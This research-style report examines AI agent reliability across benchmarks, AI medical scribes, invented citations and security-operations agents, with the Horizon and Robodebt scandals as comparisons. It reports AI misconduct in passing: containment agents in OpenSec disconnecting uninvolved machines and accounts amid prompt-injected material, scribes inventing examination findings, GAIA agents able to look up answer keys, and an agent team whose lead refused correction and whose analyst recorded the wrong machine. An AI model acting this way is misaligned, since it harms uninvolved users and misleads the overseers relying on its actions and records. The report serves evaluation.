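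Most models scored close to 1 for coping with technical faults, but the test was mild. The software that simulated the faults made 20% of calls fail at first, then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) still failed after the retries. These conditions resemble a brief network problem, so the scores give little idea of how an agent would behave if a hospital's records system were down all afternoon.

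### What happens over long tasks

These tests last minutes, but an agent that investigates a break-in or reconciles two sets of records may take hundreds of steps, and small error rates compound. If each step succeeds independently with probability q and any failure ruins the task, an agent completes n steps with probability qⁿ. With 99% success per step, it completes 70 steps about half the time (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49). To complete 99% of 70-step tasks, it could fail only about once in 7,000 steps.

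Both assumptions in this calculation are doubtful, though people often use it to argue that agents cannot do long tasks. A failed step doesn't necessarily ruin the task, because an agent can read an error message or notice a wrong total and try again. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1% per step and the chance of completing 70 steps rises to 93%. Recovery therefore deserves its own measurement, which Pan and colleagues recommend for any agent that acts on outside systems or keeps a memory.

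An agent's failures also cluster in the tasks that don't suit it, so they are not independent. Suppose an agent fails at 0.1% of steps in half of its tasks and at 1.9% in the other half. Its average failure rate is still 1%, but it now completes 60% of the 70-step tasks.

Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, show that the simple formula can be far off. Mordi writes in a news report on the results that Claude Opus 4.5 failed 20% of the time on software tasks that take people 27 minutes. If errors arrived at a constant rate, it would fail half the time on tasks that take people about 84 minutes. It actually reached that failure rate at 4 hours and 49 minutes, so it was much better at long tasks than its failures on short ones implied.

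Dependence between steps can also make results worse than the formula predicts. If an agent writes a wrong date into its notes, every later step that uses the date will be wrong, and the agent has no new reason to doubt it. When several agents work in sequence, each may accept the previous one's mistake as fact. Whether agents mostly correct earlier errors or pass them on depends on the task, so a per-step success rate measured in short tests is a poor basis for predicting performance on long tasks. An institution that wants an agent to do a 70-step job needs to test it on the whole job.

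### Whether greater capability will solve the problem

The Princeton paper argues that reliability is a separate concern from accuracy for current agents, because they are far from perfect and two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. If an agent fails only on bookings that include an infant, the airline can send those bookings to its staff. If the same number of failures can occur on any booking, the staff have to check everything. The paper accepts that reliability would stop being a separate concern if agents improved to the point of never failing, because such an agent would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence every time.

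In *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons they could be wrong. First, choosing what to measure involves judgement, although they settled their list before running the experiments. Second, accuracy might become so high that nobody minds if the remaining errors are unpredictable. For unsupervised high-stakes work, they put that point at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on LLMs are on course to reach it. (By the 3/n rule, confirming the upper figure would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.) Third, reliability may be improving quickly even if accuracy is improving faster. If the trend in their data continued linearly, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years.

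They reject the straight line because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. This is plausible, though they cannot test it with their data. If they are right, it is fairer to compare the two kinds of progress by how much of the remaining shortfall each has removed. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, failures on the airline tasks fell by 74%, and the gap between the overall reliability score and a perfect 1 shrank by 62%. On GAIA the reductions were 57% and 32%. Reliability lags on both, but on the airline tasks it lags by less than it appears to from the raw scores.

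About five-sixths of the improvement in the airline reliability score came from predictability, which rose largely because the agents were right more often. The sceptics are therefore partly right, since some of what the team measures as reliability does improve with capability. The GAIA results are better evidence for the Princeton view. GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but it was hardly more consistent (0.60 against 0.58) and slightly worse at telling its successes from its failures.

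### How far the results carry

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and neither involves medical notes, asylum interviews or security alerts. The team also tried only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it, on each benchmark. The scaffold can affect results as much as the model does. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists 42% with one scaffold and 33% with another. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* later reported that a third scaffold scored far higher, especially after the team corrected some grading errors, and the team declared the benchmark solved. Pan and colleagues warn that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the judge and the running conditions.

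Measuring reliability is itself prone to error. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues reported consistency scores of 30% to 75%, but outside readers found that the formula gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same result. After the correction, the averages across both benchmarks range from 55% to 87%. The team also found that agents could look up some GAIA answers, in a file that the test software had left accessible or on websites that host copies of the questions, and it blocked both routes. Wrong answer keys especially distort calibration, because an agent that is confident and right is marked wrong and so appears overconfident. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which the team sent to the American standards agency, calls the findings preliminary.

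The tracker's scores also do not describe the models that institutions are now buying. In late November 2026 it still listed the same 15 agents, none of them newer than May. Some later figures exist for τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In August 2026, Shopot's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* gave Claude Fable 5 a success rate of 79.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, and put Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 within about a point of it. The small spread applies only to the total score. An agent can fail different tasks on each run and still get nearly the same total, so these figures don't show whether the newer models are more consistent.

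## Errors in records and summaries, and how institutions come to act on them

Researchers could check for errors in the airline tests because they knew what the database should contain at the end. Nobody has such a reference for a medical note or an interview summary, so a mistake in one can pass as fact for years. In one test consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies is inaudible on the recording, but an AI scribe, note-writing software like that used in the English health service, recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, so a doctor who trusted the note might withhold it.

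*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found this error among 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 consultations, none with a real patient. Most of the notes date from August 2026, so they reflect how recent products perform.

### How an error gets in

The same notes contain examples of most of the ways in which a record goes wrong.

| Type of error | In the consultation | In the note |
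|---|---|---|
| Misheard or confused word | The doctor prescribes Cetraben, a skin cream | Cetirizine, an antihistamine |
| Invented content | A telephone call, so no physical examination | Findings from a physical examination |
| Omission | The doctor says the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis | The doctor's advice, with no diagnosis |
| Wrong attribution | The patient's grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother had cancer |
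| Plan recorded as fact | Somebody still has to arrange a heart tracing | The clinic did the tracing today |

When a patient's name was inaudible, one AI scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A typist who could not make out the name would probably have left a gap or a question mark. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes left gaps, but in every identity error they confirmed, the scribe had entered something wrong rather than leaving a gap. One would expect this of a model trained on examples, since a typical clinical note has a name at the top and an examination section in the middle.

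Asking a model for information can also lead it to invent some. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and found that no model offered any unless the prompt asked for them. An empty box for examination findings on a form may similarly lead an AI scribe to invent them, though Naser did not test this.

Omissions are harder to spot than invented details. A doctor may notice a drug they never prescribed, but to notice a missing symptom they have to remember the conversation or listen to it again. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that this brings back some of the work the scribe was meant to save. Automatic checkers also have trouble finding omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a checker that had access to the patient's record and agreed with clinicians on 93% of the statements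 in hospital summaries, but it checked only those statements, not whether the summaries had left anything out.

### How often it happens

To count errors, Fox and colleagues had an AI model check every note twelve times, eleven times for a different known kind of mistake and once for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 errors that remained came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes.

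The scribes had no access to patient files, which in a real clinic would often supply the name and the date. Excluding invented names and dates, the figure falls to 24.8%. Two clinicians then judged samples without knowing the models' verdicts. One upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and the other upheld all 12. But they also accepted as errors all 13 candidates they saw that the models had rejected. Either the strict count misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with anything flagged as an error.

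The strictness of the review changed the result more than anything else. When Fox and colleagues replaced the instruction to refute wherever possible with a lenient one, the same model accepted 79% of a sample of candidate errors instead of 9%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in that sample contained an error. A hospital that compares error rates from two vendors therefore learns little unless both vendors counted errors the same way.

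The unit matters as well. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* cites an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 sentences and found invented content in 1.47% of them, along with an omission rate of 3.45%. If errors are independent, a note of 20 sentences has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 26%

of containing at least one invention. An error in one sentence in 68 and an error in one note in four can thus describe the same scribe, and a vendor can choose which to advertise. (The evaluation did come from people affiliated with a vendor, as Fox and colleagues note.)

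Ontario officials tested more products on far fewer conversations. Twenty AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase each wrote up two simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). All 20 made mistakes. Twelve recorded incorrect information, such as the wrong drug, and nine invented something. Two conversations per product are too few to estimate an error rate. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, adds that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025.

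The largest study of AI answers to news questions comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant issue in 45% of them (EBU, 2025). Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of the answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated news. Bad sourcing thus accounts for most of the 45%, and it also explains why Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers.

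These assistants have since moved to newer models, and they were already improving. The share of answers with a significant issue in the BBC's own results fell from 51% in its first study to 37% some months later, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC. The fall is encouraging, but more than a third of answers still had significant issues, and no later round has tested the models of late 2026 in the same way.

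### Whether human records are better

Doctors' own notes are also full of errors, as defenders of AI scribes point out, and a few studies have compared them with notes written by AI.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes written from recordings of 97 outpatient visits in October 2024. For each visit, one note was written by a specialist and the other by software from Suki, a company that employed some of the researchers. Reviewers who did not know which notes were AI-generated found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians'. They rated the physicians' notes as slightly more accurate and the AI notes as more thorough, and they preferred the AI note more often, by 47% to 39%. A smaller trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 pairs of notes.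 The AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 overall and the clinicians' notes 34.6, though the clinicians' notes again scored slightly higher on accuracy.

A study by the American health service for veterans found a much larger gap in favour of the clinicians. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged visits, and 30 raters scored the notes blind. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The AI notes were worse even on thoroughness.

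The choice of recordings probably explains much of the disagreement. Palm and colleagues excluded recordings with very poor sound and visits that were not in English. Some recordings in the veterans' study were difficult by design. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the doctor and patient wore masks. In the noisy visit, clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to the medical reference service epocrates. A clinic with quiet rooms may get notes about as good as a doctor's, while an emergency department with the same product may not.

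None of these studies measured the arrangement that hospitals use, in which a doctor corrects the AI's draft. A later section covers how well people catch errors in such drafts. The studies also leave out what doctors do with the time saved. A geriatrician told JMIR, a medical publisher, that a scribe let him look at his patients while they talked and got him home half an hour earlier.

Human and AI errors also differ in how they repeat. One doctor may habitually forget to write down a diagnosis, but the doctor in the next room usually doesn't have the same habit. All 53 dropped diagnoses that Fox and colleagues grouped together came from a single product, which dropped them in both of the note formats they tried. Such a fault can recur in every clinic that buys the product.

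### What a spot check finds

An institution that cannot check every summary may check a random sample. Suppose an AI tool writes a million summaries a year and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are seriously wrong. A check of 200 would find one on average, but has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of finding none. Even if it finds none, the error rate could be as high as 1.5% (by the 3/n rule, at 95% confidence), or 15,000 wrong summaries a year.

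A random check is even weaker when errors concentrate in one kind of case. Suppose that 1,000 of the million interviews were with speakers of a dialect that the transcription software cannot handle, and that every one of those summaries is wrong. The other 4,000 errors are scattered over everybody else. The chance that a random 200 includes no speaker of the dialect at all is

(1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

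The checker would probably report an error rate of about half a percent, which is correct as an average, but the rate for applicants who speak the dialect is 100%. If the checker draws one of their summaries, the error looks like an isolated slip because the sample contains no others like it.

Real errors are concentrated in some notes. In the study by Fox and colleagues, the typical note had no confirmed error, while the worst had 18 findings (some were repeats of one error). The noisy recording in the veterans' study suggests one cause, which often affects the same people repeatedly, such as patients who always come with an interpreter.

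Checking ten summaries of interviews in the dialect would be enough to expose the fault, but the institution can sample them separately only if it records which dialect each person speaks. A complaints procedure can help with groups that nobody thought to check, if people can see the summary of their own interview.

### How an error spreads and loses its origin

Few people have followed AI errors from one document to the next, because the truth is usually hard to establish. Scientific references are an exception, since a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and obscure publications had always left some references without a match to any known work, so the researchers attributed to AI only the excess over the rate before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the excess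 was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the four collections they studied and 1.9% in the fourth, a library of social science and law papers. They estimate that the four collections took in 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Most of these fake references appeared one or two at a time, among real ones, in papers that otherwise looked normal. Fewer came from papers full of fakes, which an editor could reject.

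Each stage of checking removed some of the invented references, but most remained. The moderators of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, rejected papers with unusually many invented references, though they were not looking for them specifically. An estimated 78.8% of invented references got through. Zhao and colleagues then took 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references from a similar site and checked the versions published in journals, where editors and expert reviewers had read them. Of the invented references in these papers, 85.3% were still in the published version. If both rates applied to the same papers, about two-thirds of invented references would get through both stages.

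After publication, the false reference enters the tools that people use to check references. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar, a search engine for research, lists a growing number of nonexistent works because other papers cite them. A careful author who looks one up may find it listed there. Developers also train language models on open research papers, so a later model may learn the false reference as fact.

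An error in a medical file can take a similar route. The scribe's note with the aspirin allergy goes into the patient's record, and a doctor copies the allergy into a referral letter. The hospital's AI tool then summarises the file and lists the allergy without mentioning the date or the recording it came from. A reader who finds the allergy in two or three documents would naturally take that as confirmation, although all of them go back to one inaudible answer. Listening to the recording could settle the matter, if the clinic kept it, but the apparent confirmation may leave people little reason to check.

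Qualifications disappear in the same way. A doctor says that the problem is "possibly" an infection, and a shorter version leaves out "possibly". If each new summary has a 10% chance of dropping the word, there is a 41% chance that the word will be gone after five rounds (1 − 0.9⁵). The 10% is only an illustration, but once the word is dropped, a later summariser who sees only the previous summary cannot restore it.

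Errors in AI-generated text can reach the people who make decisions. A Canadian provincial government paid the consultancy Deloitte for a million-dollar report on its shortage of nurses and doctors. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, the report cited several studies that do not exist and attributed them to real researchers. A minister who reads such a report sees a consultant's finding with a footnote and has no reason to suspect that a language model was involved.

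Court filings do get checked, because opposing lawyers and judges have every reason to look up the cases in a brief. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

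The fall is good evidence that this particular error is becoming rarer, since there is little sign that lawyers have stopped using AI. It is weaker evidence of a decline in errors that are harder to look up. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database tracks only fake citations that a court addressed. Hicks lists further mistakes, up to arguments that subtly harm the client, and Zhao and colleagues consider real sources that do not support the claim more common and harder to detect than invented ones.

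Scientific references were still getting worse in August 2025, when the data end, even though models had improved. Errors can increase despite better models if people use them more. If a new model makes half as many errors per use and people use it three times as much, the number of errors rises by 50%.

### How institutions defend a wrong record

An institution that has acted on a record has reasons to defend it, because admitting one error may reopen many other cases. Two scandals that did not involve LLMs show how far institutions can go to defend their records. One concerned ordinary accounting software and the other a fixed formula.

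In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and when Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held them liable for it. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that involved Horizon evidence.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. Castleton could not afford a lawyer for the trial. Because he had signed the branch accounts, he had to prove them wrong, without access to Horizon's inner workings. In January 2007 the High Court found that the system had been working properly. It ordered him to pay the money and the Post Office's costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

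A group of 555 subpostmasters got that finding overturned in December 2019, when Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that its first version was not "remotely robust". He also found that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. The group settled for £57.75 million and kept about £12 million after legal and funding costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024.

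That Act did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. In July 2026, critics were still accusing the department of stalling on a review of these cases, Computer Weekly reported in *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

A change in the law made such cases harder to defend. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping this rule. It considered the rule impractical for complex networks and accepted the view that most computer errors are either easy to detect or caused by data entered incorrectly. Parliament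 repealed the section in 1999, just as the Post Office was installing Horizon. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The presumption that a computer was working correctly is useful because, without it, a defendant could demand expert testimony on every bank statement and phone record. But the evidence that a computer was faulty usually belongs to whoever runs it. Fujitsu, for example, kept a log of known errors in Horizon, and a subpostmaster who had never heard of the log could not ask for it.

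In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on how criminal courts should treat material produced by software. The call closed that April. The ministry suggested exempting routine items, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, from any new rule. The call collected opinions and did not itself change the presumption.

The errors in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, came from its method of calculation rather than a software bug. To find people who had earned more than they declared while on benefits, officials took each person's yearly income from the tax office and divided it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose somebody earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed unemployment benefit for the other six months, correctly declaring no income during that time. The formula assigned them an income of A$500 in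 every fortnight, including the 13 on benefit, so the system calculated a debt for money they had been entitled to.

People who received such a letter had to disprove it, often with payslips from years earlier. Before the scheme, officials had commonly asked employers for the figures. Members of the appeals tribunal rejected the averaging method in individual cases, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department did not appeal these decisions and kept using the method for everybody else. In November 2019 the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was not valid. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

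Several features of these cases would carry over to records that an LLM writes. The burden of proof would again fall on the person harmed by the error. An asylum applicant whose summary leaves out an account of torture has to notice the gap and persuade an official that it matters, just as Castleton had to show that the accounts were wrong. An appeal may also cost more than is at stake for one person, and then the error stands even if a court would have corrected it.

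In one respect, an LLM's errors may be harder to contest than those of Robodebt or Horizon. Robodebt applied the same formula to everybody, so a single test case could undo the whole scheme. With Horizon, experts could examine the code that contained the bugs. An LLM may omit something from one summary and get the next one right, and there is no faulty line of code to show a judge. Each person might have to prove their error separately.

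They could do so with the original recording or transcript, the AI's first draft and the changes a person made to it. These would be the audit trail that subpostmasters lacked, and an institution can decide to keep them before anyone complains. It would also need to know which version of the software wrote the record, so that an expert could rerun the case. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number from any of the three AI scribes they tested.

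## AI that sorts security alerts and responds to attacks

A security alert that an AI wrongly closes usually stays closed until the attacker does some damage, whereas a person harmed by a faulty summary may eventually find it on file.

### From an alarm to a disconnected computer

A *security operations centre* (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks, often around the clock. Detection software checks logins, downloads and network traffic against rules, such as one that flags many failed passwords in a minute, and raises an alert when one matches. First-line analysts close the alert as harmless or escalate it to more experienced colleagues, who search the logs to find out what happened. If it is an attack, responders try to stop it from spreading, which is called *containment*. They may disconnect a computer, block an internet address or lock a user's account.

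In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the workload of a nine-person security team at an American supercomputing centre. The centre's network monitor alone raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day. About 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were *benign triggers*, in which the rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate reason. For instance, a security team's own scheduled scan looks much like an intruder's. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that analysts elsewhere also attribute most of their false alarms to benign triggers.

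To recognise a benign trigger, an analyst has to know the organisation, or look up who owns the machine and what it normally does. Nine people can't do that 24,000 times a day, so security teams automate. Since 2020, a router at the supercomputing centre has automatically blocked some suspicious addresses, and *CORTEX* (2025) describes software that closes harmless alerts by imitating analysts' past decisions. An AI agent goes further by choosing what to look up. According to *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026), AI was fast becoming a mainstay of security operations by November 2026.

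The agent can mistake a harmless event for a threat (a *false positive*) or miss a real threat (a *false negative*). Only the false positives reach an analyst who can correct them.

### Why most escalated alerts are false

Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts, of which 20 are real. An AI system catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly escalates 5% of the harmless ones. It passes on 19 real alerts (0.95 × 20) and 499 false ones (0.05 × 9,980). Only 3.7% of the alerts that reach an analyst are real, although the system is right 95% of the time, because harmless alerts are so much more common. In general,

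share of escalated alerts that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of all alerts that are real (the *base rate*), d is the share of real alerts that the system catches, and f is the share of harmless alerts that it escalates. The table shows what happens to the same 10,000 alerts when the error rates change.

| Real alerts caught | Harmless alerts escalated | Real alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Share that is real | Real alerts closed |
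|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 499 | 3.7% | 1 |
| 99% | 5% | 19.8 | 499 | 3.8% | 0.2 |
| 95% | 1% | 19 | 100 | 16% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 19 | 10 | 66% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 12 | 10 | 55% | 8 |

Analysts' workload depends far more on how many harmless alerts the system escalates than on how many attacks it catches. A manager who looks only at workload would therefore prefer the system in the last row, which sends analysts 22 alerts instead of 518 but closes 8 of the 20 alerts about real attacks. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, since a system that closed every alert would be right 99.8% of the time. A spot check of 200 closed alerts would have only a 2% chance of including the one real attack that the system in the first row missed.

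Real attacks often make up a far larger share of test cases than of the alerts an analyst sees at work. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built by their employer, Amazon Web Services, on 794 simulated cases, 60% of which represented real incidents. The agent caught 97.1% of the real incidents and wrongly escalated 26.6% of the false ones, so about 84% of its escalations were correct. If only 20 of 10,000 alerts were real, an agent with the same error rates would escalate about 2,655 false alerts and 19 real ones. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the test's false cases were designed to look suspicious and many everyday alerts are easier to dismiss.

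One attack can also set off many alerts, so a missed alert is not necessarily a missed attack. In November 2021, an intruder got into a badly configured database server at the supercomputing centre and used it to attack other computers, which set off more than 1,000 alerts. Other attacks set off none, and the network alerts could not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks at the centre during those four years. Better triage would not have helped with those four.

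### How triage agents miss attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do before they close a real alert. Its test, ALERT-BENCH, dates from October 2026 and replays four days of recorded network activity that included one attack campaign. An agent receives one alert at a time and can search the surrounding logs before closing or escalating it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. The researchers compared five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

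The simplest design, which makes up to three searches before giving a verdict, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst design, which generates questions to check its verdict before revising it, missed 70.2% and processed more than six times as much text per alert.

Across the five designs, agents wrongly closed attack alerts 602 times. In 211 of these cases, their searches had returned no records. An empty result can mean only that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine, but the agents tended to treat it as a sign that nothing was wrong. ReAct, a design that chooses each search based on the last result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 30.3% when it found some. Some attacks may leave fewer traces, so the empty searches may not explain the whole difference.

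An operations centre could easily overlook this habit because it usually leads to the right answer. Investigations without records also correctly closed 937 harmless alerts. The habit would look even better with a realistic base rate.

Self-review made the verdicts worse. A design called Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts when it reviewed its own work, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. The design with checking questions corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. Self-Refine made most of its changes without finding any new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting evidence it already had. The agents also ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, although a wrong closure is harder to correct.

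Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, to avoid these faults. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. Another is given the evidence, but not the reasoning behind the verdict, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge then decides whether to close the alert, which it may do only if positive evidence shows the activity was harmless or if the search was thorough enough. It can also request more evidence. With the same model and alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts (7 of 225) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

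AIDA escalated as many as 18.4% of the alerts largely because 18% of the alerts in the test came from the attack. It wrongly escalated only 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. If 20 in 10,000 alerts were real, analysts would receive about 19 real alerts and 117 false ones at the same error rates. AIDA took about 13 seconds per alert and cost about 11 cents, so running it at the supercomputing centre would cost between $2,600 and $14,600 a day.

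These are very good results on a narrow test. Two detection rules, both for web-server errors caused by the attacker's scans, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Somebody who escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, fewer than AIDA did. The test therefore shows little about how AIDA copes with varied attacks, although nobody could have known in advance that those two rules would work so well, and such errors may well be harmless on another network. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts, including one of the two in which the intruder obtained administrator rights. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, it missed one of the 20 attack alerts among 337 alerts. Each agent also judged each alert only once, so the figures leave out the variation between runs that the Princeton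 team measured.

The 40.4% also needs careful interpretation. The simplest design escalated 134 alerts from the same campaign, and an analyst who followed up any one of them would probably have found the intruder. If an intruder sets off only one alert, the agent has only one chance to escalate the attack.

Newer models make fewer mistakes when they don't have to find the evidence themselves. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models an alert and the relevant recording of network traffic. GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one set and 34 of 35 in another. Its one error in the smaller set was dismissing a real attack. That set had only five real attacks, so GPT-5 missed 20% of them despite being 97% accurate overall, though five attacks are far too few to estimate a miss rate.

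AI models are still weak at finding the evidence of an attack. In *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test from September 2026, eleven models had to reconstruct long, stealthy attacks from logs. On average, they retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the logs could have revealed, and the records they cited in their reports supported only 25.0%. Anand (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* that the kinds of errors models make also depend on how the logs are laid out and how the instructions are worded. The buyer of a finished product may not control either.

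Some of the favourable evidence for triage agents comes from very small tests. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an LLM agent triaged six invented alerts perfectly. The score of a rule-based system in the same test suggests that four of the six represented real attacks. An agent that catches four out of four could still have a miss rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

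### Disconnecting the wrong machine

An AI agent that can contain attacks may do damage by acting too readily. In January 2026, *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested this with four models and 40 simulated incidents each. An AI attacker sends a deceptive email, uses a stolen password, moves to other machines and tries to copy data. The defending agent has 15 steps to read logs and emails, disconnect machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. Some of the material it reads contains prompt injections.

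The models took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of the incidents. Whenever they acted, they had correctly identified the real threat, but they also acted against uninvolved machines, domains or accounts. Barnes concludes that the models lack restraint rather than the ability to detect attacks. The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Incidents in which it acted (of 40) | Incidents with a wrong action | Wrong action, as a share of incidents in which it acted | Average step of first action |
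|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |

Barnes credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with partial restraint because it took a wrong action in the fewest incidents. But it did nothing in 15 incidents, and the scoring did not penalise a model for letting the attack continue. In the incidents where it acted, it was wrong about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. The four models had looked at trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions.

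The sample was only 40 incidents, so the true rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%. Barnes works at a company, Arc Intelligence, and built OpenSec to train such agents as well as test them, so Barnes has a reason to want to show that they need training. The study did not compare the four models with humans, and newer models have superseded all of them.

Later studies suggest that the problem persists, though they measure different things. In *LEGION* (2026), Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, had agents investigate attacks in simulated companies where innocent employees also log in from abroad or copy many files at night. The agents' reports included 82% to 88% of the internet addresses, domains and similar traces that belonged to the attack. But only 61% to 72% of the traces in the reports came from the attack, so a responder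 who blocked everything listed would also block many innocent ones. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on cleaning up after a break-in and found that the models reliably discover the problem behind an alert but struggle to look for further problems and to remove everything the attacker left.

Adding agents does not necessarily keep a system from disconnecting the wrong machine. In a simulated incident from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the analyst agent worked out which machine the attacker controlled and objected that the lead agent had disconnected a different one. The lead agent refused to change the target. The analyst agent then entered the wrong machine in its final record, although the record's text named the right one.

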